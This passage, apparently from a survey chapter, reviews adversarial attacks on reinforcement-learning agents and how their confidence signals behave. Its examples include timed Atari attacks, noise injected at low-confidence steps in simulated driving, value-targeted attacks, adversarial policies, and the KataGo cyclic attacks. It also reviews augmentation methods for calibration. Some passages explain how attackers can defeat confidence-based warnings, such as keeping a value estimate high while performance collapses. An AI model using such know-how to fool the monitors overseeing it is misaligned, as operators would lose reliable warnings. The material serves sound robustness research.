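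In other attacks, the tester trains a second agent whose reward is the victim's loss. This agent either picks the false observation directly or picks an action for the victim, and a gradient method then finds an observation that produces that action. A learned attacker can cause less damage now in order to cause more later. An early version that used planning, the "enchanting attack" in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017), predicted future video frames and steered game-playing agents into a chosen state more than 70% of the time.

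Mohan and colleagues tested 192 combinations of attack and defence on the lunar lander and a highway-driving task. Some common defences did more harm than the attacks they were meant to counter, while averaging recent observations consistently worked well.

### Striking when the agent has a strong preference

Lin, Hong and colleagues also used the agent's own action probabilities to decide when to attack. They computed the gap between the most and least preferred actions,

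c(s) = max π(a|s) − min π(a|s),

and altered the observation only when c reached a threshold. For the three four-action examples given earlier, c is 0.96 for the agent with 0.97 on one action, 0.48 for the agent torn between two actions, and 0 for the agent with four equal probabilities.

In Pong, c is small while the ball is far from the paddle, when a wrong move does no harm. It is large when the ball is about to arrive, and altering one frame at that moment made the agent move the wrong way and miss. Across five Atari games, these timed attacks cut the return as much as attacks on every frame, while altering a quarter as many frames.

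A well-trained agent therefore tends to prefer one action strongly when a mistake would lose a lot of reward. A high action probability can indicate that the choice matters a lot, as well as that the agent is likely to be right. An operator who paid less attention whenever the top probability was high would be less attentive at exactly the moments this attack targets.

### Noise at low-confidence moments of a drive

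Sharif and Marijan (2023), in *ReMAV*, disturbed a simulated car when its confidence was low. A PPO agent drove the car in the CARLA simulator, steering from camera images. They recorded its ordinary driving and trained a network to distinguish the car's situation-action pairs from an imitator's. They used the network's output as a confidence score. Whenever the score fell more than two standard deviations below its average, the test added a tiny amount of noise to either the camera image or the movements of pedestrians and other cars.

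The table gives error rates on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over 50 episodes. Where a cell has two figures, the first is the error rate with noise in the image and the second is the rate with noise in the other road users' movements.

| When the noise was added | Hitting pedestrians at a crossing | Leaving the road at a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| At random steps | 0.06 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.13 |
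| At every step | 0.07 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.01 |
| At low-scoring steps | 0.33 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.50 |

Noise at low-scoring steps also raised collisions with other vehicles at the junction from 5% to about 35%, and collisions with roadside objects at the crossing from 0% to 24%. On an empty straight road, the car hit nothing and left its lane only slightly more often.

Oddly, noise at every step did much less damage than noise at the low-scoring steps alone, and in one case the car left the road less often than with no noise at all. Constant noise may have changed the car's route so that it never reached the difficult moments, or 50 episodes may be too few for stable rates. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

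The result is compatible with the Pong attack because the two studies define "confidence" differently. The Pong attack uses the policy's action probabilities, while the driving score measures how typical a situation-action pair is of the car's recorded behaviour, which is closer to familiarity. A policy can strongly prefer an action in an unfamiliar situation, and both attacks would then strike. The driving study also doesn't show whether the score predicts failure in ordinary traffic. Testing this would require comparing scores before crashes with scores from safe drives, all without added noise, and the car seldom crashed under those conditions.

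### What an attack does to the readings

The agent computes its action probabilities and value from the false observation, so both describe a situation that doesn't exist. If the false observation resembles one in which a different action is clearly right, the agent can assign a high probability to the wrong action and predict a high return. For PPO agents whose action distributions are bell curves of fixed width, entropy can't change under any attack.

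In *CIVA*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked an agent's value estimate directly. The agent, DreamerV3, keeps a running internal summary of past images, which dilutes the effect of any single altered frame. They first recorded which small image changes lowered the value estimate and found that these lay mostly along a few shared directions. During play, the attack searched only 32 directions instead of all 12,288 image values and smoothed its changes from frame to frame. On a simulated walking robot, it cut the return by 26%, from 952 points to about 704.

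This attack makes the agent underestimate its prospects, so an operator watching the agent's value estimate would see a warning. The warning results from the attacker's choice of target. An attacker with the same access could also require the value estimate to stay high while the return falls, and a test of a confidence signal would need to include that attacker.

The same experiment measured how far each attack shifted the action probabilities, but the size of the shift poorly predicted how much the return fell. One older attack, which tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible, produced a shift of 0.75 but lowered the return by only 2%. Another produced a shift of 1.00 and lowered it by 23%. An operator also couldn't measure this shift while the agent is in use, because that requires the true image for comparison.

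The table separates what these studies used or measured as confidence from what they measured as harm.

| Study | Number related to confidence | Role of that number | Harm measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin, Hong and colleagues | Gap between action probabilities | Times the attack | Return |
| Sharif and Marijan | Learned score of typical driving | Times the noise | Collisions, leaving the road |
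| *CIVA* | Value estimate; shift in action probabilities | Target of the attack; reported as a result | Return |
| Mohan and colleagues | None | None | Return, risk and safety measures |

None of these studies compares predicted success rates with actual ones, so they don't measure how far calibration falls under attack. They do show that someone who knows an agent's confidence readings can use them to attack it.

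### Training against attacks

One defence adds a penalty to training whenever a small change in the observation would change the action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' penalty improved returns under strong attacks for PPO, DQN and a third algorithm. Another defence trains the agent on episodes that include an attacker. The next section discusses whether altered training data improves confidence itself.

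When the penalty works, it also leaves any alarm based on action probabilities with less to detect, because the policy has learned to give nearly the same probabilities with and without an attack. This does no harm while the actions stay good. But if a stronger attack makes the actions worse, steady probabilities beforehand are no evidence that the agent was safe.

Robust training can also leave old weaknesses in place. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features across MDPs*, looked for "high-sensitivity directions" in six Atari games. A direction is a pattern of changes to the pixels. It is highly sensitive if a small change along it greatly reduces the return while a random change of the same size has little effect. Korkmaz computed a direction from a single frame of an ordinary agent's play and added that pattern to every frame seen by an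 agent that had undergone this kind of robust training.

| Game | Random noise | Direction from an ordinary agent in the same game | Direction from an ordinary agent in another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 2% | 40% | 55% |
| Pong | 2% | 100% | 66% |
| BankHeist | 6% | 76% | 24% |

The figures show how far the pattern lowered the agent's score, as a share of the gap between its normal score and the worst possible score, averaged over ten episodes. In Pong, a pattern taken from an undefended agent reduced the defended one to the worst possible score, so an attacker doesn't always need access to the defended agent. Korkmaz limits the total change to the image, whereas robust training commonly limits the change to each pixel, so some of these patterns may exceed what the defended agents trained against.

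Korkmaz measured scores and actions, not confidence, but the paper cites Korkmaz's earlier work on inaccurate values for non-optimal actions in adversarially trained agents. If those values are wrong, any confidence signal based on the gap between the best action's value and the others is wrong too.

### Why a weak attacker flatters an agent

Every result under attack depends on how strong the attacker was. A learned attacker has its own training settings, such as its learning rate, and poor settings produce a weak attack that makes the victim look robust. Earlier studies typically trained 30 to 200 attackers against each agent, while *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) trained 2,328. Of these, 1,296 choose the action they want the victim to take (432 settings, each run three times), 600 choose the false observation, and 432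 first learn a value function for the victim and then try to minimise it.

Suppose one setting in 100 produces an attacker that breaks a given agent. A random sample of 30 settings would include at least one of these 26% of the time, and a sample of 200 would include one 87% of the time. With more than 2,000, the tester would almost certainly find one.

Reusing settings that worked on another agent doesn't solve the problem. Andam and colleagues ran the same 432 settings of one attacker against agents with six different defences, and the strongest 5% for each overlapped little. A tester who tunes an attacker on one agent and reuses it on another may be comparing a well-attacked agent with a barely attacked one.

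The kind of attacker matters too. The table shows average returns on Walker2d, the two-legged robot, under the most damaging attacker of each kind.

| Defence used in training | No attack | Attacker picks the observation | Attacker picks the action | Attacker minimises a learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice against an attacker that picks actions | 5,781 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |
| Penalty on changes in action probabilities | 6,129 | 401 | 591 | 803 |
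| Penalty on estimated worst-case return | 4,627 | 2,155 | 3,620 | 3,190 |

A tester who used only picked observations to attack the top-row agent would report a 19% loss of return, but the attackers in the last column reduced its return by 72%. Picking observations did the most damage to the other two agents. The returns vary widely between episodes, but the differences in the top row are large.

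An average over attackers can also hide the problem. In another comparison by Andam and colleagues, one agent ranked first on both the mean and the median, even though some attackers reduced its performance to almost nothing. They prefer to average over only the few per cent of attackers that do the most damage.

They measured only return, but the same difficulty applies to confidence. If a success predictor stays calibrated against 30 attackers, that may only mean that all 30 were weak. These attackers were also not rewarded for keeping the victim's forecast high. Finding the worst case for a forecast requires a separate search that rewards the attacker for failures that occur while the forecast is still favourable.

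### Opponents that make only legal moves

An attacker often can't tamper with the agent's sensors. For example, a pedestrian can walk in front of a car but can't edit its camera image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent could cause the same kind of failure just by how it moves. They use "adversarial policy" to mean an opponent trained to defeat one particular agent whose network no longer changes.

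The victims were simulated robots that had learned to run, wrestle and take penalty kicks by playing against earlier versions of one another for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million steps and was rewarded only for winning. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker won 47% of episodes. The adversarial blocker won 86%, even though it fell to the ground in a contorted position and never stood up.

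Gleave and colleagues then hid the opponent's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner lost 78% of episodes against the ordinary blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed, not by getting in its way.

Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the failures. An opponent that moved at random and one that lay limp were also unlike anything in the runner's training, but each won less than 1% of episodes. A detector that flags any unfamiliar opponent would also flag these harmless ones.

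The researchers fitted a statistical model to the internal activity of the victims' networks during ordinary games, and activity during adversarial games was much less likely under that model. A density detector applied to this activity might therefore warn of an attack. This remains a suggestion, because the study measured win rates and network activity but not action probabilities or value estimates as signs of confidence.

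In wrestling, where a player who falls over loses immediately, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of episodes, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. Four-legged robots, which have fewer joints to observe, were harder to exploit than human-shaped ones. Further training against an adversary protected the victim from it, but a new search produced another adversary that won by physically interfering with the victim instead.

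### KataGo's forecasts in the games it lost

These robots were far from perfect players, so their failures might only reflect weak training. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program and played far better than any human. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

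KataGo also outputs its confidence, as a probability of winning the game. This probability comes from the value head, a part of its network trained on the results of an enormous number of games that KataGo played against itself. The value head is a success predictor of the kind described earlier. Another part of the network gives probabilities for the next move. Before each move, a tree search tries out possible continuations and uses both outputs to judge them. Search effort is measured in visits, each roughly one position examined.

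The adversary could put any position through KataGo's network but couldn't see its weights. It trained against an early version of KataGo and then stronger ones, using the network to predict KataGo's replies. When KataGo played without search, the first adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, when the scoring rules favoured the adversary. The researchers then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing until passing can't affect the result. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

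A second adversary, trained against the protected version, exploits a more serious weakness. In what is called the cyclic attack, it gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then captures the whole ring. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary is a weak player and loses to amateurs. The table shows its results against KataGo without the passing rule.

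| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used 600 visits per move. KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and at 10 million it takes over an hour to choose a move on good home hardware.

For most of a typical game, KataGo forecast a win with more than 99% certainty. Then the forecast collapsed, often just one move before KataGo lost the ring of stones. The adversary's forecasts for the same games were less certain and changed much more slowly.

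Wang and colleagues plot these errors as cross-entropy, which is −log f if KataGo wins and −log(1 − f) if it loses, where f is its forecast probability of winning. With natural logarithms, a 99% forecast gives a cross-entropy of 0.01 if KataGo wins and 4.6 if it loses, while a 50% forecast gives 0.69 either way. They average the cross-entropy at each stage of the game, counting back from the end. In the games KataGo lost, the curve stays well above the one for ordinary self-play and comes close to it only 40 to 50 moves before the end. This is consistent with KataGo's forecast collapsing just before the capture, since a game can go on for many moves afterwards.

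Counting only failures makes even a calibrated forecaster look bad, as the rocket example showed, but it excludes few games here because the curves come from games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo lost 97.3% of the time. Forecasting a 99% chance of a win in each of those games gives a Brier score of about 0.95, while always forecasting KataGo's actual win rate of 2.7% would give 0.03.

The value head may still have been right about the games it learned from. In self-play, both sides have the same blind spot, so the side with the ring probably keeps it and wins. The forecast failed because the opponent had changed, and KataGo's network receives no information about its opponent. Calibration depends on the mix of episodes, which in a game includes the choice of opponent.

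### What deeper search changed

With more search, KataGo lost fewer games, as the table shows, and judged the decisive positions more accurately. The change between the last two rows is uncertain, since 72% of 50 games has a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 83%, but the overall decline in losses is clear.

Search doesn't solve the problem, probably because it evaluates the positions at the ends of its branches with the same value head. If a branch ends before the capture, the ring is still intact in the final position, and the value head rates that position as a win. Evaluating thousands of such positions provides no independent check. Search helps once enough branches reach the capture, but by then the warning is least useful.

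The network contains some information about the ring. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differ by a single stone, which completes the ring in only one of them. A few channels in one late layer responded very differently to the two positions, and later training against cyclic positions changed those channels. Engineers could look there for an internal warning sign, but only once they know that rings are the problem.

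### Defences and the attacks that beat them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of its 50 games against one later version. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and two more defences.

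| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A year of training on cyclic positions, to December 2023 | Another cyclic attack | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| The same | "Gift" attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| Further training, to May 2024, with positions from both attacks above | A larger, oblong ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring with a small group inside | 42% at 65,536 visits |
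| The same | A long ring, found by a separately trained adversary | 81% at 512 visits |

The gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, gets KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board stops KataGo from recapturing. A group that had seemed dead then comes back to life. Training this adversary took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. The attack becomes less effective than the cyclic attacks as KataGo searches more.

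The nine-round defence alternated between training an adversary to beat KataGo and training KataGo to beat that adversary. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attacks it had trained against, yet the adversary in the table's last row beat it after using less than 5% as much computing. Human players find the various rings much alike and about equally easy to defend against. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning a general defence.

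Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer and trained it to professional level. Cyclic attacks beat this version too, so the original network design can't be the sole cause. The researchers suspect self-play, in which an agent meets only an opponent with the same habits and gaps.

Their results also partly support the defences. Victims that search more are harder to beat, and attacks on the trained versions win less often than the original attack did. Wang and colleagues think much more training of this kind could plausibly make KataGo too resource-intensive to exploit. But win rates don't show whether the retrained value heads now lower their forecasts earlier when the agent is in danger. An agent could lose half as often and still forecast a 99% chance of winning in every game it loses, so its operator would get no better warning of those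 losses.

### Is Go unusual?

Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. A single move can capture a large group of stones and turn a winning position into a lost one, and a ring is an awkward shape for a network that analyses the board by combining small patches. Go programs also don't use the training methods designed to make programs for other games, such as poker and Stratego, hard to exploit.

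Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier settings for achieving robustness. Go programs are far better than people, whereas many other AI systems of the time were not. Opponents have a limited set of legal moves, and because the game is adversarial by nature, playing well and resisting attack should be the same thing. If years of work haven't removed a known weakness in Go programs, the researchers see little reason to expect better in less favourable settings.

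Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. The adversary, trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Playing on a public server, the expert won over 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the attack against several more programs.

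However, all of those are Go programs that learned in similar ways. Outside Go, legal moves also defeated the simulated wrestlers and runners, but those agents' confidence was not measured. The evidence that trained agents lose to adversaries is therefore much broader than the evidence that they predict success while losing, which comes mainly from KataGo.

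## Does data augmentation make confidence more reliable?

Augmentation can keep an agent's actions and value estimates steadier when irrelevant details of a scene change, but that doesn't make the value estimates accurate forecasts of success. Engineers use altered data to train an agent on more varied scenes, to test a trained agent on altered versions of the same situation, and to retrain an agent on failures that a search has found.

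### How altered copies enter value learning

Kostrikov, Yarats and Fergus (2020), in *Image Augmentation Is All You Need*, trained agents to control simulated robots from 84-by-84-pixel images. The agent stores its experience and learns from random samples of it. Each time the training program samples a stored image, it adds a four-pixel border by repeating the edge pixels, then cuts out a random 84-by-84 window. This shifts the picture by up to four pixels in each direction. The agent sees unaltered images while acting.

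The alteration must preserve value. For every action a,

Q(f(s, ν), a) = Q(s, a),

where f alters the state s and ν specifies the alteration, such as the size of the shift. Small shifts roughly satisfy this, but mirroring doesn't. A mirrored cat is still a cat, but in a mirrored game the reward recorded for moving left belongs to moving right.

Their method, DrQ, processes each stored step (state s, action a, reward r, next state s′) as follows:

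1. Make K altered copies of s′. In each, let the policy pick an action and let the network estimate its value.
2. Average the estimates to get the target, y = r + γ (1/K) Σ Q(f(s′, ν′_k), a′_k).
3. Make M altered copies of s and adjust the network to reduce (1/M) Σ (Q(f(s, ν_m), a) − y)².

For the robots, K and M are both 2. With both set to 1, DrQ is essentially RAD, the method of *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020), which simply trains on altered observations. RAD also works on numerical readings, for example by multiplying them all by one random factor. On one simulated task, this scaling scored 4,554 points, compared with 2,222 for adding random noise. Scaling would be a doubtful choice for the lander, because a craft that is 20% higher and falling 20% faster may need a different action.

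On a running task, averaging the target can't explain most of the drop in target variation from RAD to DrQ. Hu, Jiang and Weng (2024), in *Revisiting Data Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the standard deviation of the target values between shifted copies. It was 0.321 for RAD and 0.225 for DrQ, close to the √2 reduction expected from averaging two independent estimates. But it was already down to 0.234 in a version with two copies of the current state and only one of the next state, which doesn't average the target.

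### Noisy targets or biased ones

Stronger alterations cause more trouble. Random convolution passes the image through a random filter that changes its colours and textures, and random overlay blends in an unrelated picture. Suppose the next state is worth 100 points, but a network that hasn't been trained on odd colours values three altered copies at 60, 95 and 130. The same stored step then gets a different target each time the program samples it, and the errors carry over into the value estimates for earlier states.

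Hansen, Su and Wang (2021), in *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, identify this as a main cause of unstable training. Their method, SVEA, computes the target y without the strong alteration. The network then learns to predict that target from both a plain and an altered copy of the current state, by minimising

½(Q(s, a) − y)² + ½(Q(f(s), a) − y)².

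Hu and colleagues dispute the diagnosis. When they used random convolution in the targets, the targets didn't vary much, but the trained value function had a much larger bias. They suggest that the network needs more updates to learn to ignore such a wide range of alterations, and extra updates did help. This matters to anyone who uses the values as forecasts, because comparing altered copies of an observation can reveal noise but not a bias that makes them all agree on a wrong value.

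### Penalties for inconsistency

Altering observations causes a different problem in PPO, which compares an action's probability under the new policy with its probability under the old one. Suppose a policy gives an action a probability of 0.5 on the original image and 0.1 on a recoloured copy. If the program recolours the image only for the new policy, the ratio is 0.2, though it should be 1 because the policy hasn't changed. Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by running ordinary PPO on plain images and adding two penalties:

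G_π = Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s) / π(a|f(s))],

G_V = (V(s) − V(f(s)))².

G_π is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the action probabilities on the plain and altered images. If two actions have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the plain image and 0.5 each on the altered one, G_π is 0.37. The method is called DrAC, and *Adaptive Data Exploitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes it with these terms.

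Both penalties compare the network's output on the altered copy with its own output on the plain image. If the policy gives 90% to the wrong action on the plain image, G_π trains it to do the same on the altered copy. If the value function predicts 150 points for a craft that is bound to crash, G_V trains it to repeat that prediction on the altered copy. For agents with action values, Hu and colleagues recommend comparing the altered copy's value with the training target y, which at least includes the reward just received. They show that this comparison has a smaller bias under their assumptions.

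The order of the two policies in the KL penalty can also affect confidence read from entropy, because swapping them changes the divergence. When the plain policy is held fixed and comes first, as in G_π, the penalty only pulls the policy's probabilities on the altered copy towards the plain policy's. In the reverse order, the penalty contains the negative entropy of the policy on the altered copy, so reducing the penalty also raises that entropy. Hu and colleagues found this version less stable. Like PPO's entropy bonus, it could also make an agent look less certain, in this case about altered images.

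Penalties of this kind improve consistency. On the running task, adding one to DrQ cut the average divergence between the policy's probabilities on two shifted copies from 0.293 to 0.099. These penalties can also improve play. Raileanu and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games and tested them on the full range of levels. With the best alteration for each game, RAD averaged 131% of ordinary PPO's test score and DrAC averaged 138%. The best alteration was hard to guess. Colour changes worked best for Ninja, but random convolution worked best for Jumper, which looks similar.

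### Randomised physics

A simulator can also augment the dynamics by drawing new values for friction, mass or motor strength in each episode, which is called domain randomisation. Unlike a shift of a few pixels, a change in physics can alter both the correct action and the chance of success, so the agent's confidence should change too. Under stronger gravity, the lander should fire its engine earlier, and its forecast of success should fall if a safe landing has become less likely.

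Like the rocket's constant gauge, a forecast can be calibrated across all episodes together but too low in weak gravity and too high in strong gravity. With randomisation, a predictor can learn the difference, provided that it can infer the gravity from the craft's motion.

Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, describe the limits of this practice. Choosing sensible ranges takes expert knowledge, and even detailed simulators omit some real effects. Sampling also covers few of the possible combinations of settings. Their problems involve up to 39 physical parameters, and allowing only a low and a high setting for each would give about 550 billion combinations. In their earlier work, they generated millions of terrains but could try only a few sampled sets of physical parameters on each.

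Their remedy starts with a recording of the real robot. A neural network estimates which simulator settings could have produced it, along with the remaining mismatch between simulator and reality. The network keeps a range of plausible settings because no single setting reproduces everything and real recordings are scarce. The policy trains further in those settings only after an anomaly suggests it is likely to fail. "Calibration" in their title means fitting the simulator to the robot. A better fit might make forecasts from simulation more accurate, but that would need to be tested separately.

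### Scoring consistency

A tester can probe a trained agent by making several altered copies of one situation, each preserving the correct action and the chance of success. Action consistency is the share of copies on which the agent picks the same action as on the original. Confidence consistency is the share on which its confidence stays within a set tolerance, such as 0.05, of its original value.

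Suppose a version of the lander is steered using camera images and has drifted to the right of the pad, so it should move left. The tester makes ten copies of the current image with different backgrounds. Each of the four agents below gives its chosen action a probability of 0.90 on the original image.

| Agent | Action on the original | Actions on the ten copies | Probability of the chosen action on the copies | Action consistency | Confidence consistency |
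|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | Left on all | 0.87 to 0.92 | 100% | 100% |
| B | Left | Left on all | 0.60 on four, 0.90 on six | 100% | 60% |
| C | Left | Left on seven, right on three | 0.87 to 0.92 | 70% | 100% |
| D | Right | Right on all | 0.87 to 0.92 | 100% | 100% |

Agent D is wrong every time but has the same scores as agent A. Agent C's confidence does not indicate when its action flips. Agent B loses points for confidence although its actions are perfect. Consistency scores therefore need to be reported with a measure of whether the actions work.

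The closest measurement on reinforcement-learning agents comes from Raileanu and colleagues, who changed only the background in Procgen games and used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the action probabilities before and after. The divergence is 0 if the probabilities don't change, and it is calculated in the same way as the mutual-information measure of disagreement between dropout passes. It averaged 0.25 for ordinary PPO, 0.19 for RAD and 0.16 for a version of DrAC that selects augmentations automatically. Augmentation made the policies steadier, but the background still affected them.

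Value estimates also change when observations are altered. Hansen and colleagues compared the values that DrQ agents, already trained with small shifts, gave the same observations before and after various alterations. Random convolution and overlay changed the values a lot, and even the small shifts changed them slightly.

In the lander example, an agent that always moves left would be perfectly consistent, so a tester also needs changes that *should* alter the action. Mirroring the image is one such change, and it would expose this agent. In a project at Carnegie Mellon University, students tested a driving system called RAP by inserting jaywalking pedestrians into 48 recorded scenes, producing 144 edited scenes. They also made edits that added road debris, broken-down cars or traffic signs, and measured how far RAP's planned path changed.

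They also calculated how hard the car would have to brake to stop in time for each pedestrian. At 10 metres per second, stopping within 20 metres takes a deceleration of 2.5 m/s², while stopping within 5 metres takes 10 m/s², which is about the limit of a car's grip. A system that can't stop for the nearer pedestrian may still have made a good decision, but it should forecast a collision.

### What is known about calibration

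The studies of RAD, DrQ, SVEA and DrAC evaluate agents mainly by return or success rate, not by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but some of their results show how augmentation could affect a forecast. Hansen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm in one fixed scene and tested it in 25 others with different camera positions, colours, lighting and backgrounds. The last column gives the error each arm would make in the new scenes if it always forecast its success rate from training.

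| Task | Alterations in training | Success in training | Success in new scenes | Gauge error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a mark | Small shifts only | 100% | 60% | +40 |
| Reach a mark | Random convolution, targets included | 59% | 77% | −18 |
| Reach a mark | Random convolution, SVEA | 100% | 89% | +11 |
| Follow a moving mark | Small shifts only | 100% | 69% | +31 |
| Follow a moving mark | Random convolution, targets included | 60% | 89% | −29 |
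| Follow a moving mark | Random convolution, SVEA | 100% | 96% | +4 |
| Push a cube | Small shifts only | 76% | 26% | +50 |
| Push a cube | Random convolution, targets included | 13% | 12% | +1 |
| Push a cube | Random convolution, SVEA | 72% | 48% | +24 |

SVEA reduces the confidence gauge's error on every task compared with small image shifts alone, because success in training carries over better to the new scenes. However, the gauge is most accurate for a robot arm that almost never pushes the cube to its target. The gauge is also hypothetical, and a trained success predictor might behave quite differently.

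Direct evidence on calibration comes from computer vision. Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *AUGCAL*, adapted image models from simulated to real pictures, such as from video-game streets to photographs of real ones. They altered the simulated images during training and added a calibration penalty, the absolute difference between the model's average confidence and its accuracy. They justify the combination with a bound of the form

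calibration loss on real images ≤ ½ d + ½ × average squared calibration loss on simulated images,

where d measures how far the real images differ from the simulated ones. The penalty reduces the second term, and suitable alterations reduce d. But d equals 1 even for a perfect match, so the bound never falls below 0.5. It explains the design but guarantees little.

In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' tests on labelling every pixel of a street scene, ECE fell from 5.3% to 3.4% with one adaptation method and from 2.9% to 2.5% with a stronger one. In recognising single objects, it fell from 7.7% to 6.8%. Confidence also separated mistakes from correct predictions better in all three cases, but with the first method, average confidence on wrong pixels stayed at about 83%. They also tried rescaling a finished model's confidence using simulated images. This made calibration on real images worse, whether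 or not they altered the simulated images first.

These results may not hold for agents. The bound assumes that the same image has the same correct label in both worlds. For an agent, the equivalent assumption is that the same situation gives the same chance of success, which fails if the real physics differs from the simulation's. An agent's actions also affect what it observes next, whereas a vision model's answer doesn't affect the next image.

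Altered copies can also help adjust confidence after training. In *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023) mix an image classifier's original prediction with a weighted combination of its predictions on altered copies. If the mixture would change the predicted class, they reduce the copies' weight until it doesn't. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a 90% probability of being a cat, but the copies together give it 30%. With a starting weight of 0.8 on the copies, the mixture is 42%, which would change the class. Reducing the weight to 0.66 brings the mixture to 50.4%, which keeps the answer "cat" but with much lower confidence. The researchers report better calibration than several standard methods.

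A robot could average its success forecasts over altered camera images in the same way, but each image would require an extra network pass. Fitting the weights would require the outcomes of finished episodes.

### Retraining on failures

Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, use a driving system's uncertainty to choose which new scenes to create. The systems they retrain learned mainly by imitation, not from reward. SPHINX scores each frame of a simulated drive by

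ρ = λ₁Γ + λ₂U + λ₃Δ,

where the λs are weights. Γ is the share of the system's visual focus that falls outside relevant areas such as lanes and vehicles. U is its uncertainty about steering, throttle and braking, and Δ is how abruptly those controls change. To get U, SPHINX runs the system several times with dropout, an ensemble or small changes to the input, sorts the outputs into bins and computes their entropy. If five passes all give the same steering bin, the steering entropy is 0. If they split three to two, it is 0.67.

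A vision-language model examines the sequences around high-scoring frames and describes what went wrong. A language model then plans a scene with the same difficulty, and SPHINX rejects or repairs scenes that break the physics or traffic rules, fail to run, or no longer pose the original problem. The driving system trains again with the accepted scenes added to its data.

Averaged over five kinds of dangerous scene, the four systems tested succeeded 22% to 37% of the time before retraining and 86% to 93% afterwards. When they were retrained on scenes from two other generators, they succeeded 42% to 54% of the time with one and 58% to 70% with the other. In one example, a car was driving the wrong way towards the system. Before retraining, the system kept the throttle open and braked fully only at the last moment. Afterwards, it released the throttle and braked early.

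Do and colleagues measured success but not calibration. Their test set pooled scenes from all three generators, including SPHINX, so each retrained system had an advantage on scenes in the style it had trained on. The comparison also doesn't separate the uncertainty score's contribution from that of the visual focus or the language models.

The formula can also miss confident failures. A driving system that focuses on the right vehicle, gives the same output on every pass and steers smoothly gets a score near zero, even if it is about to crash. Retraining on high-scoring frames could therefore remove many hesitant failures but leave the confident ones, so a larger share of the remaining crashes would come without warning. Do and colleagues don't test whether this happens.

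### Familiar with the alteration

If a tester reuses the alterations from training with a consistency penalty, steady confidence mostly shows that the training worked. KataGo's retraining had a similar limit, because KataGo was still vulnerable to new ring-shaped attacks after practicing against known ones.

The SVEA agents' scores depended heavily on how well the training augmentation matched the test conditions. In five simulated control tasks, agents trained with random convolution averaged 895 points when the colours changed, and agents trained with overlay averaged 889. With video backgrounds, the averages were 687 and 848. Overlay adds unrelated pictures to the scene, much as a video background does, whereas convolution mainly changes colours and textures. In the two walking-robot tasks with video backgrounds, the convolution agents scored below agents trained with small shifts alone,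 though the scores varied widely. The SVEA-trained driver mentioned earlier likewise coped with new weather but almost never with new roads.

These results measure returns, but confidence could follow the same pattern. An agent might be calibrated under new colours and badly overconfident against a video background. To check, a tester can leave one whole kind of alteration out of training, then compare the agent's forecasts with outcomes separately for the kinds it trained on and the kind it didn't. Leaving out only particular colours or pictures is a weaker test, because the agent has still practised ignoring changes of that kind.

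## Can agents forecast their own failures, and do they decide better for it?

Some robot policies and language agents produce a number that can serve as a forecast of success on a whole task, which we can compare directly with the outcome. The robot policies in this section are vision-language-action models (VLAs) that learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, while the language agents were tuned by reinforcement learning. Researchers have improved the forecasts of both, but a better forecast helps only if it changes what the agent does next.

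### Action probabilities as a forecast

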